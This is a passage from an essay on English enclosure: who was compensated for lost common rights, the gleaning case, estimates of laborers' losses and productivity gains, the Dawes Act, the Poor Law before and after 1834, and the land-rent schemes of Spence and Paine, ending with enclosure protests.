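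Many commoners also paid something for their land, so they had less rent to lose. If an unfree peasant's lord took half the harvest, as in the estimate Brenner cites, the peasant in the example would already have been living on 0.5. A copyholder whose fixed dues had lost their value through inflation would have kept nearly all the rent and had far more to lose. Cohen and Weitzman include customary dues in the fuller version of their model, which they think best fits the period from about 1450 to 1750. In their view, many later enclosures only gave legal form to changes that had already happened.

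The assumption of equal shares is the hardest to defend for England. Cohen and Weitzman argue that open-field villages were roughly equal, but accept that land was unequally distributed in many of them by the fourteenth century. Most laborers in Shaw-Taylor's villages had no common rights. In the example, they would have earned a wage of 0.5 while other people took the rent. An enclosure that left labor's share unchanged would have raised their pay to 0.75, even though it made uncompensated commoners poorer.

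When the land is put to a labor-saving use, its owners no longer need much labor, and the wage of landless workers falls from 0.5 to 0.15. Full compensation for the lost rent would not help these workers, because all of it would go to the people who had held rights to the land.

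## Which English commoners were compensated, and what did the rest lose?

Enclosure commissioners gave land to people who could prove a common right, and usually gave nothing to people who had only used the common. Heldring and colleagues describe a consensus among historians that there was little corruption, and quote the historian W. E. Tate's view that commissioners had "almost an excessive regard for legality". E. P. Thompson called enclosure class robbery, but he too thought it had followed the rules, which property owners had written.

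### Five households with a cow each

Suppose that five households each keep one cow on the same common, and that commissioners then divide the common up. The cows are equally good, but the households have different claims to the pasture:

| The household's claim | Who gets land in exchange for the grazing | What the household has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Freehold | The household | A plot of its own and a share of the bill |
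| Copyhold of inheritance | The household | A plot, usually on the old customary terms, and a share of the bill |
| Tenancy at will | The landlord | Whatever the landlord chooses to let, at a new rent |
| Rented cottage with a common right | The cottage's owner | The cottage without the grazing |
| Use on sufferance | Nobody | No grazing |

The commissioners treated copyholders as owners because a copyholder's heirs could take over the holding under the custom of the manor. For a tenant at will's land, they dealt only with the landlord, who might re-let the enclosed farm to the same tenant at a higher rent or merge it with another farm.

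The owner of the rented cottage receives the compensation for the cow's grazing, because the right belongs to the building. The owner might then lower the rent, but this would not necessarily make up for the tenant's loss. Suppose the cow brings in £8 a year and £2 of the cottage's yearly rent is for the grazing. If the owner takes £2 off the rent, the family is still £6 worse off, unless the people who looked after the cow can earn £6 another way.

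Households that had been allowed to use the common without a legal right to it had no claim to present to the commissioners. Some enclosure awards set aside a small plot, usually controlled by trustees, to supply the poor with fuel. Squatters who had been on the waste for about twenty years could often keep their huts and gardens, but newer arrivals had to buy their plots or leave.

Arthur Young had promoted enclosure for decades before concluding that most Acts had harmed the poor. In 1801 he wrote that the poor could truthfully say, "I had a cow, and an act of Parliament has taken it from me".

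Other commoners had often restricted poor people's access long before any commissioners arrived. *Co-operation and conflict* (Healey, 2015) gives examples from manor court records. In 1542, Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire limited cottagers to two cattle, a mare and a calf. In the same decade, Millom in Cumberland banned lodgers and squatters from grazing any animals. Bausley, on the Welsh border, ruled in 1670 that no inhabitant without a right of common could graze animals on the common. The tenants who sat on manor juries had good reason to make such rules, because a growing population was putting more pressure on the same grass. Many manors also wrote down their customs in this period. Healey suspects that the written versions favored the better-off tenants, who could read and knew how the courts worked, and may have helped to shut out the poor.

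### Why living in a village gave no right to its common

Residents might have had a claim of their own if the judges had decided Gateward's case differently. Healey dates the case to 1607, though some accounts put it in 1603. Gateward had grazed animals at Stixswold, and argued that custom allowed everyone living in the village's old houses to do so. Edward Coke's report of the case gives several reasons why the judges rejected his argument.

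One reason was that a resident might have no lasting legal interest even in the house. A tenant at will could hardly have a stronger claim to the common than to the building. The judges also pointed out that a commoner could normally extinguish a common right by giving it up. If the right belonged to residents, nobody could extinguish it, because the next resident would have it again. They also objected that no lord could improve the waste if such rights existed. They accepted a custom that let residents use a path to church, because walking on land takes nothing from it.

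Land subject to the kind of right Gateward claimed would therefore have been very hard to enclose. A lord could buy out freeholders one at a time and wait for leases to end, but there would always be residents to claim this right. Poor families could not have sold it in a bad year or lost it when a landlord died. The judges regarded these features as defects, though they would have made the right a good safeguard.

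Residents did better if they had a legal body to hold the right for them. In *Mellor v Spateman* (1669), the court accepted that a corporation could acquire common of pasture through long use. In *Goodman v Mayor of Saltash* (1882), the House of Lords repeated that an undefined and changing group of people could not acquire a right to take things from land or water through long use. But it upheld a long-standing fishing right at Saltash, a chartered borough, by presuming that someone had once made a valid charitable gift of it. People who grazed cows at Stixswold could also point to long use, but Saltash had a corporation, which few villages had.

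### The right to glean

After harvest, poor people gleaned, gathering the grain that the reapers had left on the ground. Women and children did most of this work, which was important to many laboring families. Gleaning took place on private fields, so even families without common rights could take part.

The leading case came from Timworth, a Suffolk parish with about 150 people. Mary Houghton had collected barley from James Steel's field after the harvest, and Steel sued her and her husband for trespass. A similar claim on behalf of the poor in general had failed in 1786, so the Houghtons claimed a narrower right. They said it belonged only to poor people legally settled in the parish, meaning those entitled to poor relief there, and applied only after the farmer had carried the crop away.

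The Court of Common Pleas ruled against the gleaners in *Steel against Houghton et Uxor* (1788). Lord Loughborough, one of the judges, thought a right to glean was inconsistent with property, which "imports exclusive enjoyment". He argued that everyone could share something that never ran out, such as a stream, but not a farmer's grain. The farmer alone had cultivated the land, and the gleaners did no work in return. Gleaning customs also varied from place to place and were unknown in some districts, so they could not be part of the general law of England. He also argued that the right would hurt the poor by cutting farmers' profits. Farmers would then be less able to pay the tax that supported the poor, and people who had gleaned in the autumn might starve in the spring.

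This last argument assumes that farmers would pass some of their extra profit on to the poor, which they had no obligation to do beyond what the parish demanded. The point about cultivation applied equally to grazing rights on the stubble, but the courts enforced those rights when they came with a holding of land. One of the judges, Henry Gould, dissented. He thought there was a general right to glean, and that local rules about how to use it did not count against it.

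King (1992), in *Legal Change, Customary Right, and Social Conflict in Late Eighteenth-Century England*, looked for the local causes of the case. Steel was the fourth-largest ratepayer in Timworth. He and John Worlledge, the farmer in the 1786 case, held land in an area where good farming centered on sheep, and they may have wanted the stubble for their flocks. A local newspaper reported that Steel had meant to stop only the gleaning of barley and other soft corn. Barley had to lie in the field longer than wheat before it was carted, which made it easier to pilfer.

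The Houghtons had to pay £35 in awarded costs, more than a laborer earned in a year, plus the fees of their own two barristers. Capel Lofft, a local magistrate and writer, supported the gleaners in print and may have helped with money. Lord Cornwallis, the landowner, held nearly the whole parish. When his family sold small pieces of freehold land, it kept the common rights. By the end of 1796 the estate had completed an exchange of land that consolidated the last of the open fields, apparently without an Act of Parliament.

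Gleaning continued after 1788. King's *Gleaners, Farmers and the Failure of Legal Sanctions* (1989) shows that farmers in many places could not suppress it. But any farmer willing to pay for a lawsuit could now take gleaners to court, and they could not defend themselves by claiming a right to glean.

### How much did laborers lose?

Historians disagree about how much laborers lost through enclosure, partly because they have measured different things. Jane Humphries's *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990) examines what the commons were worth to a family that could use them. Women and children did most of the work on the commons. They milked the cow, minded the geese and collected fuel, and farmers offered them little paid work for much of the year. Humphries, like Tan, put the income from a cow at up to half of a male laborer's wage. A family that lost its cow lost the main use for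 the wife's and children's time, and the whole household then depended on wages, especially the man's. Landholders' demand for men at harvest did little to make up the loss, because a woman who had run a small dairy could not earn a wage with that skill.

In *Commoners* (1993), a study mainly of Northamptonshire, J. M. Neeson argued that common rights were widespread there. Many households held them through a few acres or an old cottage, and others relied on customs that let them gather fuel and food but were rarely recorded in deeds. On this view, enclosure destroyed a way of life in which much of the village could get by without constant wage work.

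Shaw-Taylor's finding that 85 percent of agricultural laborers had no access to common land is compatible with Humphries's estimate of what a cow was worth. If the other 15 percent all kept a cow worth half of the man's wage, and all of them lost it, the average loss across all laboring households would be 7.5 percent of the man's wage. That average would be a very poor guide to what happened to either group, because the households that had kept a cow would each lose 50 percent and the rest would lose nothing.

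Clark and Clark estimate that waste open to the landless covered 4 percent of England in 1600, or about 1.3 million acres. That seems at odds with Healey's judgment that most people in areas that still had commons had at least some access to them. Geography could explain much of the difference. A 1591 survey described grazing rules on 29 manors in southern England. Only five let tenants graze unlimited numbers of animals, and all five were in forests. Poor families in a forest or a fen may have relied heavily on land that made up only a small part of the national total, while those in a crowded Midland village had little left to use.

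Neither Shaw-Taylor's count nor Clark and Clark's includes gleaning or the sticks that families could collect without any record. These losses were probably small for each household, but many more households suffered them than lost a cow.

Shaw-Taylor provides the most direct evidence on how many laborers had common rights, but Humphries's argument still holds for the minority who had a cow. Her argument also shows why compensating the owner of a right did not protect the family that used it.

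### Owners who got land and still lost

A family whose claim the commissioners accepted could still end up worse off, partly because small plots cost more per acre to fence. A square plot of one acre needs about 278 yards of fencing, while a square plot of 100 acres needs about 28 yards per acre. Neighbors could share a boundary, but this did not remove the difference.

A cottager who owned a common right and received three acres for it would owe £36 at Turner's £12 an acre. A laborer on eight shillings a week earned less than £21 in a year. The cottager could borrow the money, if a lender was willing, or sell the land. Commissioners sometimes sold part of the newly enclosed land to cover the costs.

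A small plot was also a poor substitute for access to a large common. Two acres might be too little to feed a cow through summer and winter, so a family given that much land might not be able to keep a cow at all. The common had let a family with almost no land share pasture, a bull and a herdsman with its neighbors. Once commissioners divided the common, each family had to find these for itself. Families would have had this problem even if every plot had been worth as much as the right it replaced.

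Neeson's figures suggest that many small owners sold their land. According to Heldring and colleagues, she found that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire parishes fell by 21 percent after enclosure but did not change in parishes that were not enclosed. A general decline of small farms therefore probably doesn't explain the fall. The comparison does not show how each owner fared. Enclosure usually made land more valuable, so some may have sold for a good price and used the money to rent a larger farm. Others sold because they could not pay their share of the cost of enclosure. In both cases, the family exchanged a right that had provided milk every year for a one-time payment.

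### Did better harvests make up for the losses?

Few people without property received any of the gain from enclosure, but its size still matters. If enclosure greatly increased what the land produced, landowners could have compensated everyone who lost by it and still profited. If it raised output only a little, most of their higher rents must have come at someone else's expense.

Young thought the productivity gain from enclosure was large. In 1808 he described two neighboring parishes in Cambridgeshire with the same soil and only a hedge between them. Enclosed Childersley grew 24 bushels of wheat an acre, and Hardwicke, which was still in open fields, grew 16. Allen's 1982 comparison of open and enclosed farms, based on 231 farms Young visited between 1768 and 1770, found no significant difference in productivity. Nobody knows how Young picked these farms, although he seems to have met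 some of the farmers at the York races. Allen's later work on the south Midlands put wheat yields 1.9 percent higher in enclosed parishes.

Simple comparisons like these understate the effect of an Act on both yields and inequality, according to a Cato Institute summary (2023) of research by Heldring and colleagues. Some parishes without an Act had already enclosed much of their land by other means, so they had less to gain from one. Many of these parishes also had only a few large owners.

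To get around this, Heldring and colleagues looked for something that changed a parish's chance of getting an Act but had nothing to do with its farming. They used the committees of MPs that checked enclosure bills. A committee usually consisted of members from the area, and some were stricter than others about Parliament's procedural rules. About one bill in five failed. For each parish, the study calculates the share of enclosure petitions that succeeded in the 350 nearest parishes, excluding the parish's own. A parish in an area where most petitions succeeded was more likely to be enclosed, and the study uses only this part of the variation to estimate what enclosure did.

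The May 2024 version covers around 3,600 parishes, of which 1,163 had been enclosed by Act between 1750 and 1830. The wheat yields come from surveys made in the 1830s, when the government was converting tithes into money payments. The main estimate is that an Act raised wheat yields by 45 percent, but it is imprecise. With the study's more cautious standard errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 percent to well over 100 percent.

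The 45 percent also applies only to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chance of success in Parliament. The effect for an average parish was 75 to 78 percent smaller, or roughly 10 to 11 percent. In a separate comparison of charity-owned plots, rents rose by about 25 percent after enclosure. If land's share of income was 30 percent, this implies a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent. These figures are much closer to Allen's than the 45 percent is.

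In a January 2021 draft, Heldring and colleagues reported that enclosure raised yields by about five bushels an acre, a quarter of the average. In the 2023 and 2024 versions, they put the gain at 45 percent. For the 2021 draft, they measured how often enclosure bills had passed during the careers of each parish's own MPs, instead of using nearby parishes. They also found no effect on yields in the area that Allen had studied, so his result may have been right for the Midlands but misleading about the rest of England.

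The method assumes that areas where petitions often succeeded did not have better harvests for some other reason. Heldring and colleagues found no sign that these areas had been richer in 1525 or had better wheat land. Leaving out the nearest 100 parishes when calculating the success rate did not change the result much, but when they left out more, the effect fell to zero. This could mean that distant parishes had different committees, so their success rates are a poor predictor of a parish's own chances, or that something local affected both petitions and yields.

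They also argue that a large gain is realistic because landowners paid so much to enclose. This argument is weaker because, in Baker and Conning's model, even an expensive enclosure can profit the landowner without adding much to output.

The study is clearer about the direction of the change in ownership than about its size. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns land of equal value and approaches 1 when one person owns all of it. The average parish had a coefficient of 0.74. The 2021 draft found that an Act raised it by 0.10, but the later versions put the increase at 0.22. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* (2022) gives the increase as 30 percent, which is the same result as a share of the average. The larger estimate would take an average parish to 0.96, close to the maximum, so it may well be too high.

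This measure also leaves out most of the people who used the common without owning land, because the records list only those who owned or farmed a plot. A tenant farmer who owned no land counts as owning zero, but a laborer with no plot does not appear. If that laborer lost a cow at enclosure, the coefficient would not change.

### Title that owners could sell

The U.S. Congress gave Native Americans individual title to land that their tribes had held in common, and they lost much of it. Settlers wanted the land and had little use for the labor of the people living on it, so this case is closer to clearing people off land for sheep than to enclosing land for wheat.

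The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into individual holdings, called allotments. The head of a family normally received 160 acres, a single adult 80 and a child 40. Supporters hoped that private ownership would turn Native Americans into independent farmers. Many also believed that a personal title would protect people whose tribal lands the government had repeatedly taken.

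Congress knew that new owners might sell quickly or be cheated, so under the Act the government held each allotment in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell or mortgage it. But the Burke Act of 1906 let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent to manage their own affairs. Officials gave full title to some people who had not asked for it. Full title let owners sell their land but also made it subject to property tax, and owners with little cash lost land to tax collectors and lenders as well as to buyers. Another law let heirs sell inherited land.

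The government also bought the land left over after allotment, which it called surplus, and opened most of it to settlers. In 1934 John Collier, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, told Congress that Native American landholdings had fallen from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. He blamed sales of surplus land, sales by allotment owners, and government sales of inherited land. Congress ended allotment that year and extended the remaining trusts.

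Saleable title was only part of the problem, because tribes also lost the surplus land, which had never belonged to individual members. Common ownership had not protected tribes before 1887 either, and they had given up huge areas in treaties often signed under pressure. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men before the tribes could give up any more of their reservation. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could dispose of the land without that consent.

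The trust period protected owners from buyers and lenders while it lasted, but Congress had created the restriction and could shorten it. English smallholders had no such period. They received a plot that they were free to sell, and often a bill that they could pay only by selling it.

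## Did poor relief replace access to land?

Poor relief replaced some of the income that English laborers had once drawn from land, but on much weaker terms. People in need could ask their parish for money raised by a local property tax. They did not have to own anything, so relief reached many who got nothing from an enclosure award. But taxpayers and Parliament controlled the amount and the conditions. Parliament made the conditions much harsher in 1834, and real relief spending per person fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841.

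### What a parish owed its poor

Parliament created what historians call the Old Poor Law in Acts of 1597–98 and 1601 to prevent starvation and keep order. The economic historian George Boyer explains that prices had risen much faster than pay in the sixteenth century, cutting laborers' real wages by about 60 percent. Charity shrank in the same period because the crown closed the monasteries and many almshouses and hospitals. Four bad harvests in a row then brought famine conditions in 1595–98.

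Each parish had overseers who collected a property tax called the poor rate. They had to find work for able-bodied adults, apprentice poor children, and give money to people too old or ill to work. By 1700 every parish was collecting the tax. (Ireland had no such law until 1838.)

Under the Settlement Act of 1662, everyone had a "parish of settlement" that was responsible for relieving them. Other parishes could send newcomers back within forty days if they seemed likely to need relief. Parishes mostly removed single women, older workers and men with large families. After 1795, they could remove only people who applied for relief. Settlement gave poor villagers what the judges had refused in Gateward's case, a claim based on belonging to the parish. But the claim was on their neighbors' taxes instead of the land, and they could make it only when they were in need.

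For the first century and a half, most recipients were elderly people, orphans, or widows with young children. Farmers had little use for their labor, yet real spending per person rose by 84 percent between 1696 and 1750, largely because pensions for the old became more generous. This is good evidence that taxpayers will sometimes support people they don't need as workers. Relief was fairly cheap, however, at about 1 percent of national income, and many taxpayers presumably had elderly relatives or expected to grow old in the same parish.

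### Speenhamland and the growth of spending

After 1750, relief increasingly went to men of working age, especially in the rural south and east. In those regions, men made up about a third of recipients in 1760 and nearly two-thirds in 1820. Relief spending across England and Wales rose from 1 percent of national income in the mid-18th century to a peak of 2.7 percent in 1818–20, far more than other European countries spent.

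The best-known form of relief takes its name from Speenhamland in Berkshire, where magistrates adopted a scale of payments on May 6, 1795. The scale guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income based on the price of bread and the size of the family. Suppose a family was guaranteed 15 shillings a week and the father earned 9. The parish would pay the other 6. If his employer cut his wage to 8 shillings, the parish would pay 7 and the family would still have 15. If he earned an extra shilling, he would lose a shilling of relief. Critics feared that employers would therefore pay less and laborers would work less.

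But Speenhamland was a smaller part of the system than its fame suggests. Parishes usually adopted such scales only when food was very expensive, as in 1795–96 and 1800–01, and dropped them when prices fell. Many parishes also paid a small weekly allowance to laborers with four or more young children, and many supported farm laborers who had no work in winter.

Boyer attributes the growing need for relief to several changes in the south. Real wages for farm laborers in fifteen grain-growing counties fell by 19 percent between about 1770 and 1795. Women and children lost work in spinning and other cottage industries. Farmers also specialized more in grain, which required many workers at harvest and few in winter. Enclosure also hurt families who had used the commons, but Boyer accepts the evidence that most laborers had no common rights by then. Most of the new spending therefore cannot have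 replaced rights that the Acts had just taken away.

Poor relief replaced land in a looser sense. Little open common land was left in the south-east, so laborers there had almost nothing but relief to fall back on when wages and cottage industry declined.

### How farmers used relief to keep workers for the harvest

Farmers also had a financial reason to support generous relief. In an article for Econlib, Boyer describes three ways a grain farmer could keep enough workers for the harvest. The farmer could employ them all year, hire them by the day at wages high enough to last through the winter, or pay them only when there was work and let the parish support them the rest of the time.

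Suppose a laborer's family needs £26 a year to stay in the parish. A farmer who employs the laborer all year pays the whole £26. If the farmer instead lays the laborer off in winter and pays only £20 in wages, the parish pays the remaining £6. If farmers who hire labor pay 60 percent of the poor rate, they contribute £3.60 of this, so the laborer costs them £23.60. The other £2.40 comes from shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farmers who employ nobody.

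Farmers who hired labor could arrange this because they controlled most rural vestries, the bodies that ran parish affairs. Gilbert's Act of 1782 gave people with more property more votes, and an Act of 1818 extended this principle by allowing large property holders up to six votes each. In *An Economic History of the English Poor Law, 1750–1850* (1990), Boyer developed a model of the rural labor market to explain why these policies spread and lasted until 1834.

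County figures broadly fit this account:

| County | Relief per head, 1802–03 (shillings) | Population on relief, 1802–03 | Land under arable, c. 1836 | Workers in farming, 1821 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sussex | 22.6 | 22.6% | 43.8% | 50.3% |
| Berkshire | 15.1 | 20.0% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Suffolk | 11.4 | 16.6% | 70.3% | 55.9% |
| Durham | 6.5 | 9.3% | 54.9% | 20.5% |
| Lancashire | 4.4 | 6.7% | 27.1% | 11.2% |

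Grain farming alone does not explain the pattern, since Durham had nearly as much plowland as Berkshire but spent less than half as much per head on relief. Most of Durham's people worked outside farming, so farmers there probably had to compete harder for workers, and laid-off laborers had more places to look for a job. The historian Steven King instead attributes regional contrasts like these to beliefs about what relief was for, which he argues differed among overseers and the poor in the north and west from those elsewhere.

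Landowners sometimes tried to keep laborers out of a parish. According to The Victorian Web, some demolished empty houses to keep numbers down and to stop people who had left from returning. They then hired laborers from neighboring parishes, who could lose their jobs without adding to the poor rate where they had worked. Employers could still want their workers nearby, but the ideal laborer lived within walking distance and had a settlement in someone else's parish. A person who owned a whole parish had the most to gain by demolishing cottages, since nobody else would share the saving. It is unclear how common the practice was.

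The most expensive years of the Old Poor Law are weak evidence about how taxpayers treat people whose labor has no value, because the farmers who supported winter relief needed the same laborers again for the August harvest.

### The reform of 1834

The cost of relief alarmed many people. The economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo both wanted to abolish it gradually. Malthus argued that relief encouraged poor people to marry and have children they could not support, and proposed that no child born after a certain date should ever be eligible. After the Swing riots, a revolt by farm laborers in 1830–31, the government appointed a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws.

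Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick wrote the Royal Commission's report on the Poor Laws, published in March 1834. They saw that large farmers were passing part of their wage bill on to others, but thought this was shortsighted. They believed that laborers who could rely on relief became less skilled, honest and hardworking, which eventually reduced farm profits. Farmers would then demand lower rents, and landowners would bear much of the cost. Senior and Chadwick claimed to have found many parishes where rents had fallen by half or more.

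The Royal Commission on the Poor Laws wanted to keep relief, because its members thought it wrong to let anyone starve. Under their principle of "less eligibility", a person on relief should always be worse off than the poorest independent laborer. Able-bodied people and their families would get help only inside a workhouse. Anyone willing to live under workhouse rules was presumably desperate, so officials would not need to investigate each applicant.

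In 1834 Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which grouped parishes into unions under three national commissioners. Elected guardians ran each union, and county magistrates sat on its board automatically. People with more property still had more votes in guardian elections, and landowners could now vote as owners even if their tenants paid the poor rate. By 1839 most unions had built a workhouse or were building one.

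Many unions continued to pay some able-bodied people at home, partly because it was cheaper than keeping them in a workhouse. Historians disagree about how common this was. But spending clearly fell, and by the 1840s England was spending about as much on relief as other European countries.

### Why did relief fall?

Relief might have fallen because farmers needed fewer workers, because taxpayers gained power, or because people changed their minds about what relief did to the poor. The first is the least convincing explanation for the fall around 1834. Farmers still needed harvest workers afterwards, and real spending per person fell by a quarter between 1831 and 1836, which is very fast for a change caused by farming methods. Boyer also rejects the idea that poverty fell by nearly as much.

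Boyer attributes much of the decline to politics. The Act shifted power between two groups of property holders, from the farmers who had benefited from winter relief to landowners, who expected to pay for relief through lower rents. Workhouses also made relief less useful to farmers as a way of keeping workers. Most laborers on relief had no vote in either system, so they had depended on farmers whose interests happened to overlap with theirs.

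Beliefs mattered too. Malthus and Ricardo had spent decades persuading educated people that relief caused poverty, and landowners could now defend a tax cut as good for the poor. Beliefs and interests are hard to separate in 1834, but easier in the 1870s, when Poor Law unions throughout England and Wales cut back on relief outside the workhouse without any new regulations. A government board and a private charity had campaigned for this, arguing that such relief destroyed self-reliance. The campaign also promised lower taxes, which must have helped. Between 1871 and 1876, the number of people receiving relief outside the workhouse fell by a third.

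Poor people's attitudes to relief also changed. Before 1870, many workers believed they were entitled to relief, although they hated the workhouse. By the end of the century, most saw relief as shameful. In York in 1900, 7,230 people were too poor to afford basic necessities, but only 3,451 received poor relief at any point in the year.

Later historians criticized the 1834 report harshly. R. H. Tawney called it "brilliant, influential and wildly unhistorical" in 1926. In the 1960s, the economist Mark Blaug argued that Senior and Chadwick had confused cause and effect, and that southern parishes paid more relief because their laborers were already badly paid and often out of work in winter. The falls in wages and cottage industry that Boyer describes support Blaug's view. Relief may still have affected work or wages, and Boyer's own argument implies that it encouraged winter layoffs. But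 removing relief could not bring back the jobs and wages that southern laborers had lost.

### The Newcastle Town Moor

While most of the rural poor had to ask for relief, some townspeople in Newcastle successfully defended a claim to land. The town's freemen had the right to graze cows on the Town Moor and two adjoining commons, which together covered about 1,178 acres. The freemen belonged to the town's trading companies and were a minority of its residents.

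In December 1771, the corporation that governed Newcastle advertised 89 acres of the moor to let for cultivation. According to British History Online's *Public grounds*, a chapter from an 1827 history of the town, the freemen held meetings, raised money, and then trespassed on the land so that the corporation would have to sue them. At the trial in August 1773, their lawyer argued that the corporation had no right to let the moor. The corporation gave way, agreed to pay £300 in costs, and joined the freemen in asking Parliament for an Act.

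The Town Moor Act of 1774 confirmed that every resident freeman or freeman's widow could graze two cows. The corporation owned the soil but, according to Halcrow's history of the moor, could let no more than 100 acres at a time, for seven years, and only to improve the land. The rent went to poor freemen and widows. Glovinsky writes in *Will Glovinsky says basic income's appeal today is similar to its roots* (2026) that the townspeople planned to divide the rent equally. Under the Act, however, most residents received nothing, and the payments were small at first, averaging less than £36 a year in total up to 1812.

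The freemen had a royal charter from 1357, an organization that could collect money, and a clearly defined membership. Exclusive membership eventually became a weakness for freemen elsewhere. French (2019), in *… a great hurt to many, and of advantage to very few*, finds that English towns quickly abolished most of the freemen's privileges once more middle-class residents could vote in the 1830s. The Town Moor survived. A 1988 Act kept the freemen's grazing there and gave the public a right to "air and exercise", according to Rodgers, Hammersley and colleagues in *Town Moor, Newcastle upon Tyne*.

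### Spence and Paine

The dispute influenced Thomas Spence, a young Newcastle schoolmaster, who concluded that everyone should have a share in the land. In his November 1775 lecture, *Property in Land Every One's Right*, he argued that nobody can live without land, so denying people access to it denies them the right to live. He proposed that each parish own all the land within it and let it out in small farms. The rent would replace all taxes and pay for public services, including support for the poor and unemployed.

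Anyone who had lived in a parish for a year would become a member. The parish could never sell any land, and members would have no plots of their own to sell.

Spence later added a cash payment. In *Rights of Infants* (1797), he proposed that the rent left after public expenses be divided equally every quarter among everyone, including newborns. He guessed that two-thirds of the rent would be left. Landlords would lose their land without compensation but keep their money and movable goods.

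Glovinsky reports that in 1798 Spence put the payment at almost £10 a year for each person, when a male farm laborer might earn £28 a year. Spence's figure looks much too high. England had about seven and a half million people, so the payments would have cost about £75 million a year. That was nearly 6 percent of a contemporary estimate of all the wealth in England, most of which Spence did not intend to take.

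In the same year as *Rights of Infants*, Thomas Paine made a more moderate proposal in *Agrarian Justice*. He started from the idea that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. People who farmed it deserved to keep the value they added, but since nobody could separate this value from the soil, landowners had ended up with both. Paine concluded that they owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself, which they had not created.

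Paine wanted to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21, as partial compensation for their lost inheritance, and £10 a year from the age of 50. He worked out the cost for England as follows:

1. England's total wealth was £1,300 million, and about a thirtieth of it, or £43.3 million, passed to heirs each year.
2. A tax of 10 percent on the £30 million going to direct heirs would raise £3 million. A tax of 20 percent on the rest would raise nearly £2.7 million.
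3. Pensions for 400,000 people over 50 would cost £4 million, and payments to 90,000 young adults would cost £1.35 million.
4. The remaining £316,666 would support younger people who were blind or disabled.

Paine's fund of nearly £5.7 million was larger than the £4.3 million that parishes in England and Wales spent on relief in 1803. He pointed out that a young couple with £15 each could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres.

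Spence thought Paine was offering people far too little. Paine valued the natural inheritance at a tenth of all property, because he believed cultivation had made land ten times more valuable. Spence replied that laborers had done the cultivating, and that their spending gave farmers a market. If the laborers all left the country, he wrote, the landowners' fields would go back to wilderness. He concluded that laborers were entitled to the full rent.

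This reply is strong as long as landowners depend on laborers, but much weaker if landowners can farm without them and sell to other customers. Paine's argument for the ground-rent, like the one in Spence's 1775 lecture, bases the claim on birth rather than work, so people still have it even if nobody wants to hire them.

### Claims of ownership and claims of need

Paine wrote that he was asking for "not charity but a right". He wanted rich and poor to receive the same payments because both had lost the same inheritance. Unlike someone collecting rent, an applicant for poor relief had to be poor, and officials decided whether they were poor enough. Earning more could reduce the payment, and after 1834 the applicant might also have to enter a workhouse.

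The two kinds of claim also respond differently when landowners stop needing labor. Imagine a parish of 200 people with £400 left over from its rents each year. Under Spence's plan, each person receives £2. If sheep replace the plowmen and the surplus rises to £600, each receives £3. Under the Poor Law, the unemployed plowmen apply for relief, and the cost rises just as taxpayers lose their main reason to keep them nearby. (Paine's plan falls between the two. Everyone qualifies, and the fund would grow with the nation's wealth, but he set the payments at fixed amounts.)

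A claim based on need has the advantage of directing money to the people who most require it, such as a disabled person who could not live on an equal share. The Poor Law also had legal force and supported people for more than three centuries, while no parish ever paid Spence's dividend. The authorities imprisoned Spence several times, and Parliament outlawed his followers in 1817.

Once courts or Parliament recognized a claim as property, however, it was harder to take away without compensation. People who could prove a common right received land at enclosure. When Parliament made relief harsher in 1834, it compensated no one, because recipients had been entitled to relief only on terms that Parliament could change.

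## Did protest and the vote protect English commons?

Protest often delayed enclosure and sometimes won concessions, but it rarely gave villagers a lasting right to land. Before 1832, at most 3 percent of people in England could vote, and most farm laborers could not vote until 1884. By then most of the commons were gone, and Parliament had passed the main laws that protected the rest.

### Revolts against enclosure

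In July 1549, thousands of rebels camped on Mousehold Heath outside Norwich under Robert Kett, a prosperous local man who had enclosed land himself. Newcastle University's *Kett's Rebellion 1549* puts their number at up to 16,000 or even 20,000. The rebels formed a council of spokesmen from each district that had joined the revolt, organized the camp's food supply, and sent the king a list of demands.

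The list, printed as *Demands of Ket's Rebellion*, asked that "henceforth no man shall enclose any more" and that lords of manors stop grazing their own animals on the commons. It made an exception for people who had already enclosed land to grow saffron, because they had spent a lot of money doing so. The rebels wanted to limit what lords could do, but they did not oppose every enclosure.

The rebels won none of their demands. A royal army defeated them in August. According to The Tudor Society, the government hanged captured rebels at the oak where they had met, and hanged Kett at Norwich Castle in December. Parliament then confirmed lords' right to enclose part of the waste and made it a serious crime for large groups to gather to break down enclosures.

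The Midland Revolt of 1607 achieved a little more. Crowds in Northamptonshire, Warwickshire and Leicestershire dug up hedges and filled in ditches, mainly where landowners had turned plowland into sheep pasture. At Newton in Northamptonshire, the local gentry and their men killed about 40 or 50 people. But the crown sent commissioners to record illegal enclosures, and the court of Star Chamber punished some of the landowners. This was a concession, although it only enforced existing laws, most of which Parliament repealed in 1624.

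### Delaying an Act of Parliament

By the eighteenth century, opponents could fight an enclosure in Parliament as well as in the fields. J. M. Neeson's thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, found that most of the county's successful enclosure bills had met formal opposition, either in counter-petitions or when the committee reported on the bill. At West Haddon in 1765, opponents advertised a football match in a newspaper, and the crowd that turned up tore out and burned the fencing for the new enclosure, which still went ahead.

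These cases may make opposition look weaker than it was, because a village that stopped an enclosure early would not appear among the successful bills. Landowners in south Oxfordshire pressed for enclosure for more than half a century. The Land Is Ours' *Custom, Community and Conflict in South Oxfordshire* describes effective opposition there, much of it before anyone took a bill to Parliament.

Delaying enclosure benefited commoners. A household whose cow brought in £8 a year would gain £80 from a ten-year delay, though it would have no stronger claim to the pasture at the end.

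One of the longest disputes was over Otmoor, a wet common in Oxfordshire that seven villages used. Sir Alexander Croke, a landowner and lawyer, proposed enclosing it in 1787, but Parliament did not pass an Act until 1815. The resulting drainage works flooded land that had been dry, and in June 1830 a group of farmers cut through the new embankment. A jury acquitted them, and the judge remarked that the enclosure commissioner had exceeded his powers. Villagers took this to mean that the whole enclosure was void.

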